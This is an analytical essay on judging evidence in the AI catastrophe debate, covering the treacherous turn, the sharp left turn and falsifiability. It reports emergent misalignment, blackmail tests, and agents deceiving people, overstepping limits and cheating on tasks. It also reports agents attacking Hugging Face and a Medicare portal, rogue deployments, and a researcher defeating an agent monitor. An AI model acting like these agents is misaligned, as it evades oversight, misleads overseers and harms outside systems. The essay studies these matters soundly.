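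### A villain made from bad code

One experiment is a better test because it shows which kinds of misconduct occur together. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* several finished models, meaning they briefly trained them further on new examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning the hole. The researchers then asked the models about other subjects.

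The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic answers to general questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*. Their fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions the team had selected. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a Chinese coding model.

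They also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither group became toxic. Since the teaching examples contained the same kind of faulty code, the code alone can't explain the result. It seems to matter that the assistant was harming someone who trusted it.

Experts had not foreseen this result. Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, and they rated the actual one as highly surprising. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't have predicted it either, and called it possibly the best AI news of the year so far because it suggested that training had tied good qualities together, including secure coding. Neither side can therefore claim to have predicted the result, and everything they have said about it since is accommodation, fitted to a result they already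 knew.

The most popular explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human writing, and developers then train it to play a helpful assistant. On this account, training on examples of secret sabotage makes the model more likely to treat the assistant as a villain, so it answers other questions as a villain would. Later in 2025, OpenAI researchers found support for this in a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was linked to morally dubious characters and grew stronger after such training. They also found that a little further training on good examples largely undid the damage.

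This explanation supports Barnett and colleagues. The models' different kinds of misconduct together resembled a familiar fictional villain, and there was no reason to expect that from a tangle of alien drives. The misconduct also looked easy to correct. But the way it developed is less familiar, since a programmer who hides a bug from a customer doesn't usually start recommending that humanity be enslaved. Those worried about AI risk can also fairly point out that a narrow change to training had a broad effect that the researchers didn't intend.

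*Re-Emergent Misalignment* proposes instead that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's view better, because they regard a model's good behavior as a balance of forces that could shift in new conditions. But it doesn't show that anything alien lies beneath the safety training, because a model without that training might just imitate the worst of the internet, which people wrote. The erosion account also has to explain why the teaching examples did so little damage.

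A third explanation concerns the blackmail in Anthropic's tests, which the company attributed in May 2026 mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026). On this account the drive came from human stories, which again favours Barnett and colleagues. Omohundro's chess robot was supposed to resist being switched off because it had worked out for itself that it couldn't play once it was off. If models instead resist shutdown because they have read that AIs do, the people who predicted it were right about the behaviour but may have been wrong about the cause.

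### Why the goals themselves stay out of sight

A novice can read what Grok wrote or count the toxic answers in Betley's experiment. But people have to infer a model's goals from its conduct, and the barn example shows that many goals can fit the same conduct. Researchers can look for clues inside a model, as OpenAI did, but then the novice has to trust their interpretation. The prediction is therefore only partly exoteric.

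Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendly talk is weak evidence of friendly goals, because developers trained it until it talked that way, and a model playing a sea captain doesn't become one. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would make us suspect a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner might do that too. The objection is partly right, but we know much more about why people bake for each other than about why models behave well, and nobody adjusted the colleague's brain to produce the behavior. A model's good conduct should therefore reassure us somewhat, but less than a colleague's would.

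The two sides also disagree about which conduct matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares give most weight to strange and high-pressure situations, because a powerful AI would change its surroundings and no longer operate under the conditions it was trained in. Barnett and colleagues emphasize the millions of ordinary conversations that go well. They discount odd replies to *jailbreaks*, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its rules, because they see no reason to think a future superintelligence will operate among inputs chosen to make it fail. A novice can check both kinds of conduct, but deciding which better predicts the behavior of a far more capable system requires a theory of how training carries over to new conditions, and such theories are still esoteric.

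## Can a theory that expects no warning signs be tested?

Some of the best-known arguments for worrying about AI predict that an AI that is going to be dangerous will behave well until people can no longer correct it. They therefore predict the good behaviour that Barnett and colleagues find reassuring in millions of ordinary conversations with AI models. Since these theories also predict years without a warning sign, a novice may wonder whether anything could count against them.

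### Why a dangerous AI might behave well

Bostrom's story about the treacherous turn, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, begins with driverless trucks crashing and military drones firing at innocent people because the software misjudged a situation. Developers make the software smarter, the accidents become rarer, and the public concludes that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general AI in a closed environment. The results are as good as they could be, so the researchers release it, and it turns on them.

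Everyone in this story reads the data correctly, because smarter AI really is safer as long as cooperation is its best option. *Treacherous Turn*, a short entry on a forum for AI safety research, explains why cooperation stops being the best option. A weak agent gets more of what it wants by trading with others, but a strong enough one can take it by force and resist being shut down.

An AI could turn on people without having planned to from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it does this by being useful and charming, but eventually it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. He also imagines an AI that deliberately malfunctions in a way that teaches the engineers a false lesson. It lets them switch it off because it expects its successor to have the same goals.

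*Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book, observes that the treacherous turn defends his main argument against an obvious criticism. Bostrom didn't invent it to explain away good results, because he published it in 2014, long before anyone could test a capable language model. This distinguishes it from the excuses that rescued phlogiston, which a novice might think it resembles.

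Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, describes a danger that does not require deceit at first, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. He expects some AI to start working well far outside its training conditions, until it masters subjects such as physics and bioengineering and can threaten the world more or less alone. He does not expect its good behaviour to carry over in the same way.

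Soares's reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing comparable steers an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. He imagines a company whose AI follows instructions, answers moral questions correctly and lets its operators remove it from computer games. The staff decide that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities suddenly improve, its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive people when that is useful.

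Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets one critical try could be true on either account. The first AI able to kill everyone must not try to, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. In a 2022 list on MIRI's website of his reasons for pessimism, he wrote that people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, compares this to launching space probes. In 1982 engineers sent a software update to protect the ageing battery of Viking 1, which had been working on Mars for six years. The update overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, so the probe could never receive another correction. In 1993 NASA lost contact with Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapour had leaked and built up during eleven months in zero gravity,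 and then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had learned a lot from earlier probes, but not enough to prevent this failure.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, points out that the "one critical try" claim is partly true by definition, because nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. The first sip from a new bottle of water is also a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but it almost never is. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get hard things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. So having only one critical try doesn't mean that it will fail. Whether it does depends on how much people can learn about strong AIs from weak ones.

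Other people who worry about AI risk expect to learn quite a lot from warning signs. Sam Marks, an AI researcher, argues that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Some researchers call such premature treacherous turns "sinister stumbles". Cotra's account of how training rewards deception also suggests that some should occur.

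Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often moves from "you get one critical try" to "you can't learn anything beforehand". Yudkowsky's defenders reply that he meant only that people won't learn *enough*, and his Mars Observer example supports that reading. That claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because nobody has said how much learning would be enough.

### Two meanings of "unfalsifiable"

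In an online discussion of MIRI's strategy, Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of human extinction from AI this century above 80 per cent unless the world paused AI development. He put it below 20 per cent. He objected that MIRI rarely made new predictions about what would happen before then. He argued that a theory that supports such confidence about the outcome should also predict something earlier that others could check.

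In a later essay, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu go further. They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's method to theology, saying that the two men reason at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist and make no testable claims about the AIs that do. They also say that the two failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers could make them friendly, and then insisted that their theory had been compatible with both all along.

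Kokotajlo answered the earlier complaint by arguing that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. Suppose a room catches fire with a dog inside. One person says the fire will grow and kill the dog, a second says it will go out, and a third says it will grow but somehow spare the dog. When the fire grows, the second person is proved wrong. The first and third predicted the same events up to that point, so if one theory is untestable for now, the other is too.

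Barnett was using "falsifiable" in its more usual sense, which goes back to Popper and means that some possible observation would contradict the theory. A theory can be falsifiable in this sense even if its opposite is not. A commenter gave the example of the belief that Jesus will come again. His return would refute those who deny it, but no number of days without it would refute the believers. Kokotajlo replied that believers who think there is some chance of it happening on any given day should become slightly less confident each day it doesn't.

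The main claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is falsifiable in Popper's sense, because it would be contradicted if a superintelligence existed for a century and people flourished. But that test requires building a superintelligence, which the book argues against. Kokotajlo is right that Barnett can't treat a lack of early predictions as evidence for his own view if he expects the same things of today's models. Barnett separately argues that a theory of doom should start with a low probability because most new technologies have turned out well. A novice can accept this and still agree that recent events haven't made the theory less likely.

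Kokotajlo thinks talk of falsifiability is more useful for judging people. Fortune-tellers avoid saying anything their listeners wouldn't already expect, whereas good forecasters look for questions on which they disagree with others and offer to bet on them. By this standard, he rates MIRI above the average intellectual but below some others who worry about AI. Barnett said he wouldn't normally call Kokotajlo's views unfalsifiable, because Kokotajlo has made many detailed predictions about the next few years.

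### Can someone know the ending but not the path?

Yudkowsky responds to Barnett's complaint by arguing that endpoints can be easier to predict than the steps in between. This is true in some cases. Nobody can say when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is about one in a billion billion. A beginner who plays a leading chess program can't foresee its moves but can be sure of losing.

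These forecasts are safe because people have tested the basis for them. Physicists have measured half-lives many times, and chess programs have beaten many people. Barnett objected that the chess comparison also assumes too much about AI. It treats humanity and the AIs as two players in a game only one can win, and it leaves unclear whether "winning" means owning more than people do or killing everyone.

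Most forecasts of an endpoint also imply predictions about what happens before it. A climate scientist who predicts the temperature in 2100 also has a prediction for 2070, though not for the weather in two months' time. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should appear in the sky next week, and if it isn't there, people no longer have reason to expect the impact.

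Some dangers may have no earlier stage that anyone could observe, though, and a theory about one of them isn't false just because this is inconvenient. Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would fly because birds could, centuries before anyone had a working aircraft. One of Barnett's critics similarly argued that a machine much cleverer than people must be possible and could transform the world. That is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not to put the chance of extinction above 80 per cent, just as Leonardo couldn't have learned from birds how likely the first aeroplane was to crash.

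### What is silence worth?

The likelihood ratio can also measure how much an absence of warning signs should count as evidence. Suppose testers spend a year looking for a model that deliberately works against its developers and find none. With invented numbers, that result might have a 99 per cent chance under a theory that AI is benign, 90 per cent under a theory of hidden danger such as Bostrom's, and only 20 per cent under a theory that predicts clumsy early failures.

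The table compares each worrying theory separately with the benign one, starting from even odds.

| Theory | Chance of silence | Belief after silence | Ratio if a failure appears | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden danger | 90% | 48% | 10 | 91% |
| Early failures | 20% | 17% | 80 | 99% |

A year without warning signs is evidence against the theory of hidden danger, but only barely. It would take about 17 such years to lower belief in that theory as much as one lowers belief in a theory that predicts early failures. This assumes that each year is an independent test, which overstates the evidence, since an AI that can hide from one test can probably hide from a similar one. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that uneventful conversations with AIs are evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. But they are wrong that the theory most naturally predicts that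 people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone. As Lawfare noted in its review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares aren't worried about any AI that exists now.

A failure supports the theory of hidden danger less than the theory of early failures, because the theory of hidden danger had less to lose if none appeared. A failure may even count against it. Suppose a novice gives each of the three theories a one-third chance and then sees a failure. Belief in early failures rises to 88 per cent, while belief in hidden danger falls to 11 per cent and belief in the benign theory falls to 1 per cent. The novice should be much more worried than before, but less inclined to think that the danger will stay hidden.

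The benign theory in this example is easier to beat than the view of Barnett and colleagues, who expect AIs to go through a stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances and who name reward hacking as a plausible risk. If they had given a failure a 50 per cent chance, seeing one would raise belief in the early-failures theory from 50 to only 62 per cent when compared with theirs. Belief in the hidden-danger theory, compared in the same way, would drop from 50 to 17 per cent.

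The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a visible failure. Among theories that AI is dangerous, it favours those that predicted clumsy misconduct over Bostrom's account, in which test results keep improving. Someone who believes in the treacherous turn can answer that the agents weren't yet clever enough to see why they should behave. That is reasonable, but a theory that allows for visible failures first must also put the probability of seeing no warning signs below 90 per cent, so a decade without any would have counted against it more heavily.

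A lack of warning signs is also more surprising if a plot would need many AIs to keep quiet. Carlsmith distinguishes between a takeover by one AI alone and a takeover that needs many AIs to act together. If a plot needed 100 agents and each independently had a 2 per cent chance of giving it away, the chance that none of them would is about 13 per cent. The true figure could be much higher, because copies of one model might all keep the secret or all reveal it. Even so, silence should reassure people more about a group plot than about a single AI scheming alone. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to prevent any one AI from becoming powerful enough to take over alone, but that it is harder to rule out a takeover by a group.

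### What would change their minds?

Soares himself raised the objection that his view is unfalsifiable in 2022. He wrote that he was "naming in advance some things that I wouldn't consider negative evidence". One was that language models can learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions. He expects AIs to keep improving on measures of good behaviour before the sharp left turn, and he expects this to give people a false sense of security.

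He deserves credit for saying so beforehand, but if correct answers to moral questions are hardly any evidence that alignment is easy, then wrong answers can't be much evidence that it is hard. The same reasoning applies to the six cases of bad behaviour that he and Yudkowsky listed in support of alien drives. If those cases raise the probability of their theory, then the absence of such cases would have lowered it. If he and Yudkowsky would have been just as confident without the cases, the cases shouldn't persuade anyone else either.

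Soares also says that he might change his mind if a technical understanding of intelligence undermined his theory, or if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. He doesn't specify the levels and only hopes that he would recognise them. A superintelligence that never took the turn would convince him that he was wrong, but he admits that this would come too late to matter. He also concedes that most of the advance warning he expects is evidence that people have already seen, so those who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical.

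These conditions are of little use to a novice, because only Soares can say when they have been met. AI has become far more capable since he wrote, and may have passed one of the levels he had in mind. If he named a level now, later results could count for or against his theory.

Parts of the theories are easier to check. The treacherous turn requires an AI that can tell when people are testing it and behaves differently when they aren't. Researchers can look for both traits in weak models, and Anthropic's blackmail tests gave some evidence of the second. The AI must also judge correctly when it is strong enough to win. Its takeover attempt would also be a first try, and an overconfident AI might strike early and fail, which everyone would see. So the theory of a hidden danger must also explain why no weaker AI would make that mistake.

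The sharp left turn depends on the claim that an AI's abilities carry over to new conditions better than its good behaviour does. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the case for the reverse. It reconciles the two partly by considering how much the AI acts on its own and how closely people supervise it, though the reviewer is still mostly pessimistic. Experiments on today's models can compare how well abilities and good behaviour carry over, but a novice can't use the results to predict what would happen to a much stronger AI without also assuming that it would follow the same pattern.

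None of this supports near-certainty of doom. A person who starts from even odds needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 99 per cent, and present observations can't provide that if the theory predicts almost the same present as its rivals. Someone in the exchange with Barnett noted that if MIRI's staff had become more confident over the years, they must have seen something that fitted their theory better than its rivals, so the theory can't have been untestable all along. Another person replied that mathematicians learn new things just by thinking. That is true, and MIRI's staff may have found good arguments that way.

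But a novice can't check those arguments and has to allow for mistakes in them. Suppose an expert's argument gives a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a novice thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it contains a hidden error. If the novice would put the danger at 20 per cent without the argument, the novice's overall estimate should be about 91 per cent. If an error is as likely as not, the estimate falls to about 60 per cent. So even a novice who greatly trusts Yudkowsky shouldn't be as certain as he is.

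### Do unworried theories risk more?

Near-certainty that AI is safe has the same weakness. In the table's example, a year without warning signs is only 1.1 times as likely under the benign theory as under the hidden-danger theory. Moving from even odds to 99 per cent confidence in safety would take about 48 such years, even if each were an independent test. LeCun would need some other reason for his confidence, and it would have to be one a novice could judge.

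Almost any result also fits the claim that developers will fix problems as they go, because any fault that remains can be described as one they are still working on. Barnett and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it. They see no sharp line between AIs too weak to resist people and AIs strong enough to destroy them. Microsoft can't easily be switched off but can't take over the world either, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage in which people can still correct them.

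Yudkowsky and Soares answer the point about gradual progress by comparing AI to dragons. If you tried to enslave dragons, the adults would burn you whether they had grown up quickly or slowly. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows this, because dragons don't exist. But no AI has ever been able to take over the world either, so Barnett and colleagues' examples of cars, planes and chatbots can't show that patching would still work on one that could.

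To make a prediction as testable as those they ask of MIRI, Barnett and colleagues would have to name a fault, a way to measure it and a date by which it should be rare. Narayanan and Kapoor come closer by claiming that an AI that misbehaves in minor jobs will never get important ones. That claim would be wrong if companies gave critical work to models known to break rules, and outsiders might be able to find out if they did. But even if the claim is true, it would not keep the AI Bostrom describes out of important jobs, because that AI would do the minor ones perfectly.

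Testing whether a fix developed for one model keeps working on much stronger ones would provide evidence relevant to both sides. Repeated failures would be strong evidence against Barnett and colleagues' view. If the fixes kept working, Yudkowsky should become somewhat less confident that people can't learn enough before the critical try. That result would be only very weak evidence against Soares's theory, because he expects the fixes to work on every model until the sharp left turn.

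## How much of the evidence can outsiders see for themselves?

A year without warning signs is less reassuring if outsiders might not have heard about them. In the earlier example, which assumed that everyone would learn of any failure, a quiet year lowered belief in a theory of clumsy early failures from 50 to 17 per cent. Suppose a failure has only an even chance of becoming public. If the theory is true, the public would hear nothing in 60 per cent of years instead of 20, and a quiet year would lower belief in it only to 38 per cent.

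Most of the events that could confirm or refute a prediction about AI happen on a company's own computers. Outsiders learn the result only if somebody tells them, and the people who could tell them often have a stake in it. So novices who want to check an expert's track record first have to decide whom to believe about what happened. The residents of Santa Fe didn't have this problem, because they could see the predicted eclipse for themselves.

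### How a record becomes a headline

OpenAI's agents shared a message board before they attacked Hugging Face. Many people handled the evidence of this before the public learned of it. On July 20, OpenAI copied the storage area that held the main board, which contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million of them began with the letters that agents used to mark their messages. Most of those were fragments of larger files, which Wijk and colleagues pieced together, counting more than 70,000 messages and files. The record was incomplete from the start, because agents had also communicated elsewhere and most transcripts lacked a little of what the agent had done.

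OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators couldn't tell from that sample how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. After they pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. The investigators then substantially revised their report.

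AI agents did much of the investigators' reading and produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, later wrote that the results were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand" (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim passages of the attacking agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others.

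Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) summarised the report and conveyed its main point, but got a number wrong. It said that "thousands of AI agents" had collaborated on the board, whereas the investigators had counted about 1,200. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, but most never used the board.

For a model that a company releases, the main public document is usually its *system card*, the developer's own report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The developer has an interest in the results, and it chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to include, so a system card can mislead even if everything in it is true. In its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported that the company's progress had sped up by 1.7 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's figure in November was 1.9, because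 METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Infobae's headline said the models were advancing at twice their earlier speed, and the article explained only further down how uncertain METR considered its estimate.

### Who can check what?

How far a novice should trust a finding depends partly on who would be able to show that it was wrong.

| Who can see the evidence | Examples | What someone who doubts a claim can do |
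|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Released models, models with public parameters, published transcripts | Repeat the test or reread the record |
| Independent bodies, by permission | METR's Frontier Risk Report, the UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models | Compare different bodies' reports and ask what the developer removed |
| Only the developer | Anthropic's index of automated research, most training records | Wait for a release, a leak or a court case |

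Public evidence allows checks by people whom nobody had to invite. The software engineer who repeated METR's experiment on o3 needed only access to the model and some spare time. Rivals can check each other too. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A competitor has a motive to find faults, so a good result from one is worth more than the same result from the model's own developer. (Two companies that have agreed to test each other may also have a motive to be polite.)

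Outsiders can send questions to a released model such as GPT-5 but can't examine its parameters. They can do both with an *open-weight* model, whose developer has published the parameters. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen METR evaluation reports and marks those done in partnership with a developer. Only three had no company involvement, and all three were about the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. So most of METR's reporting on leading American models has depended on their developers' cooperation.

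Public evidence can also be out of date. Anthropic finished training the unreleased models that METR studied between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress at Anthropic hadn't sped up. The scores of the unreleased models ruled that out. A careful novice who trusted only public evidence would have reached a worse answer than one who trusted METR.

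Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research its Claude models carry out is at the other extreme. Claude models also do the rating, and outsiders can't check whether the ratings overstate Claude's share. METR did get to see informal internal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that their best model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees answered with little effort and one person's productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company. Without METR, the public would have had no independent assessment of the polls.

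Some evidence may never become public. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had carried out most of it. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. Wijk and colleagues spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers but couldn't run the deactivated model.

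### What four companies let METR see

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most ambitious example of evidence that outsiders have seen by permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR investigated whether a company's own agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against attempts to find and shut it down. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

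A novice couldn't have learned this from released models. METR also disclosed the concessions it made to learn it. No company could veto the public report, but each could remove its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through without METR telling anyone, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process and left. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider especially relevant.

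METR still criticises the companies that give it permission. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic had written in February about the risks of automated AI research, and found that the company hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and how its questions were framed.

### Incidents that come out late

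OpenAI's agents got into an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government in September. Suppose somebody had forecast in the spring that no AI agent would break into a government website before July. The forecast would have seemed correct all summer, and anyone who scored it in July would have scored it wrongly. Forecasts about incidents should therefore be scored several months after their deadlines.

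Outsiders also don't know how many incidents are still to come out. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is one side's accusation, and a novice would need to know what the state counted as an incident. But courts can order companies to hand over documents, so the case may bring out records that OpenAI would not have published by choice.

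Even an investigation that a company invites can leave out the most useful part. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to events between June 26 and July 13, although its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and kept compromising the company's own systems after July 13. The seven questions in the agreement also did not cover whether the misconduct was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those questions matter more to the dispute about catastrophe than the details of the break-in. OpenAI did invite the investigators back twice, give them more data each time, and let them publish the limits of their work.

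### Which way do a developer's interests push?

Goldman's example of drug trials was simple because everyone knew which result the sponsors wanted. It is harder to tell which result an AI company wants. A company that sells agents to banks has an obvious reason to want them to seem obedient, but a frightening result can also advertise a product, since a model that could break into any computer would have to be very capable. METR's report that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, for example, could alarm regulators but also attract investors. It came out shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public, and Scripps News said in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the sale could be the biggest of its kind ever.

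Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but a novice can't tell how much of the missing material they cover.

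The people who check and criticise the companies also have interests. METR takes no payment for its assessments, but it needs access from the companies, and Wijk and colleagues admit they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

A common rule is to give more credit to people who admit something that hurts them, because they would seldom say it if it weren't true. To use invented numbers, suppose a company with an embarrassing gap in its safeguards has a 30 per cent chance of announcing it, while a company without one has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly announcing one. The announcement then has a likelihood ratio of 30. Suppose also that a company with a dangerously powerful model has an 80 per cent chance of saying so, while a company without one has a 20 per cent chance of claiming to have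 one to impress customers. That claim has a ratio of only 4, although it sounds more alarming.

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous uses of its models, had had a gap for eleven months without anyone there noticing, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review. This embarrassing admission seems unlikely to help the company sell anything. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that the company revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose, and that this somewhat improved his opinion of it, provided it wasn't silently leaving out the worst.

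With the invented numbers, a company with a gap stays silent 70 per cent of the time and a company without one 99 per cent of the time, so silence is only about 1.4 times as likely from a company without a gap. An admission is good evidence of the fault it describes, but not good evidence that the company has no other faults.

It also matters whether the fact would have come out anyway. OpenAI said its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face attack only a day after it found out, but Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI. By contrast, nobody could have discovered that METR had held back unflattering claims if METR hadn't said so, and the admission makes METR look less independent. A novice should therefore believe the admission, and should be slower to conclude that a company did well because METR didn't criticise it.

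### Are the demonstrations staged?

Other evidence is public but may still mislead because of how researchers produced it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn human language. It says the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing, and it urges people who study scheming to avoid the same mistakes. Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models for dangers, so their criticism is hard to dismiss as a defence of the industry.

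Their criticism applies to Anthropic's blackmail exercise, which a company employee said was meant to produce visceral results. Anyone can read a published transcript of a scheming model, but the transcript doesn't show how many versions of the scenario the researchers tried first or how often the model behaved well. A novice should look for those numbers before treating the transcript as typical.

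METR partly agrees with the critics. In its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR says it gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment when it wrote the Frontier Risk Report. It relied more on incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the tasks or appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The criticism therefore weakens the evidence for power-seeking much more than the evidence for ordinary cheating. The later attack on Hugging Face changes this only a little, because the agents sought access mainly to beat one test.

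Artificial tests can still be useful, as long as people don't use them to estimate how often something happens in ordinary use. Crash tests, for example, are useful even though they can't show how often drivers crash. One exercise in METR's report was even more artificial than the blackmail scenario, because a human played the part of the AI. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic tried to defeat the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled it with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the software had also been reading the researcher's notes. The exercise doesn't show whether a model would try the same thing, but it does show that the software could be beaten and that monitoring an agent's reasoning makes this much harder.

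### What will outsiders be able to see next year?

As of December 2026, several American states are about to require some disclosure. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish their safety plans and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or sooner in some cases. California's law, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

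These rules might have shortened the Medicare delay, but only partly. Under an earlier version of the law, the 72 hours ran from when the developer determined that an incident had happened, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. If that is still the case, the rules would not have shortened the time before OpenAI noticed the access. The access would also have had to count as a critical safety incident. The New York law is aimed mainly at much larger harms, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars of damage, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

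The earlier version of New York's law also included a yearly independent audit, but National Law Review doesn't list one among the final law's main requirements. Illinois's SB 315 does require independent audits. It takes effect on the same day as New York's law, but the audits don't start until 2028.

For now, outside inspection depends on what companies volunteer. In September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised such evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, but the terms fall well short of that promise. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the four can read the company's internal messages, and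 Apollo has to tell OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes the terms for four evaluators working with OpenAI. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has six weeks, and it can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

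Employees may also hesitate to speak to the evaluators. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this.

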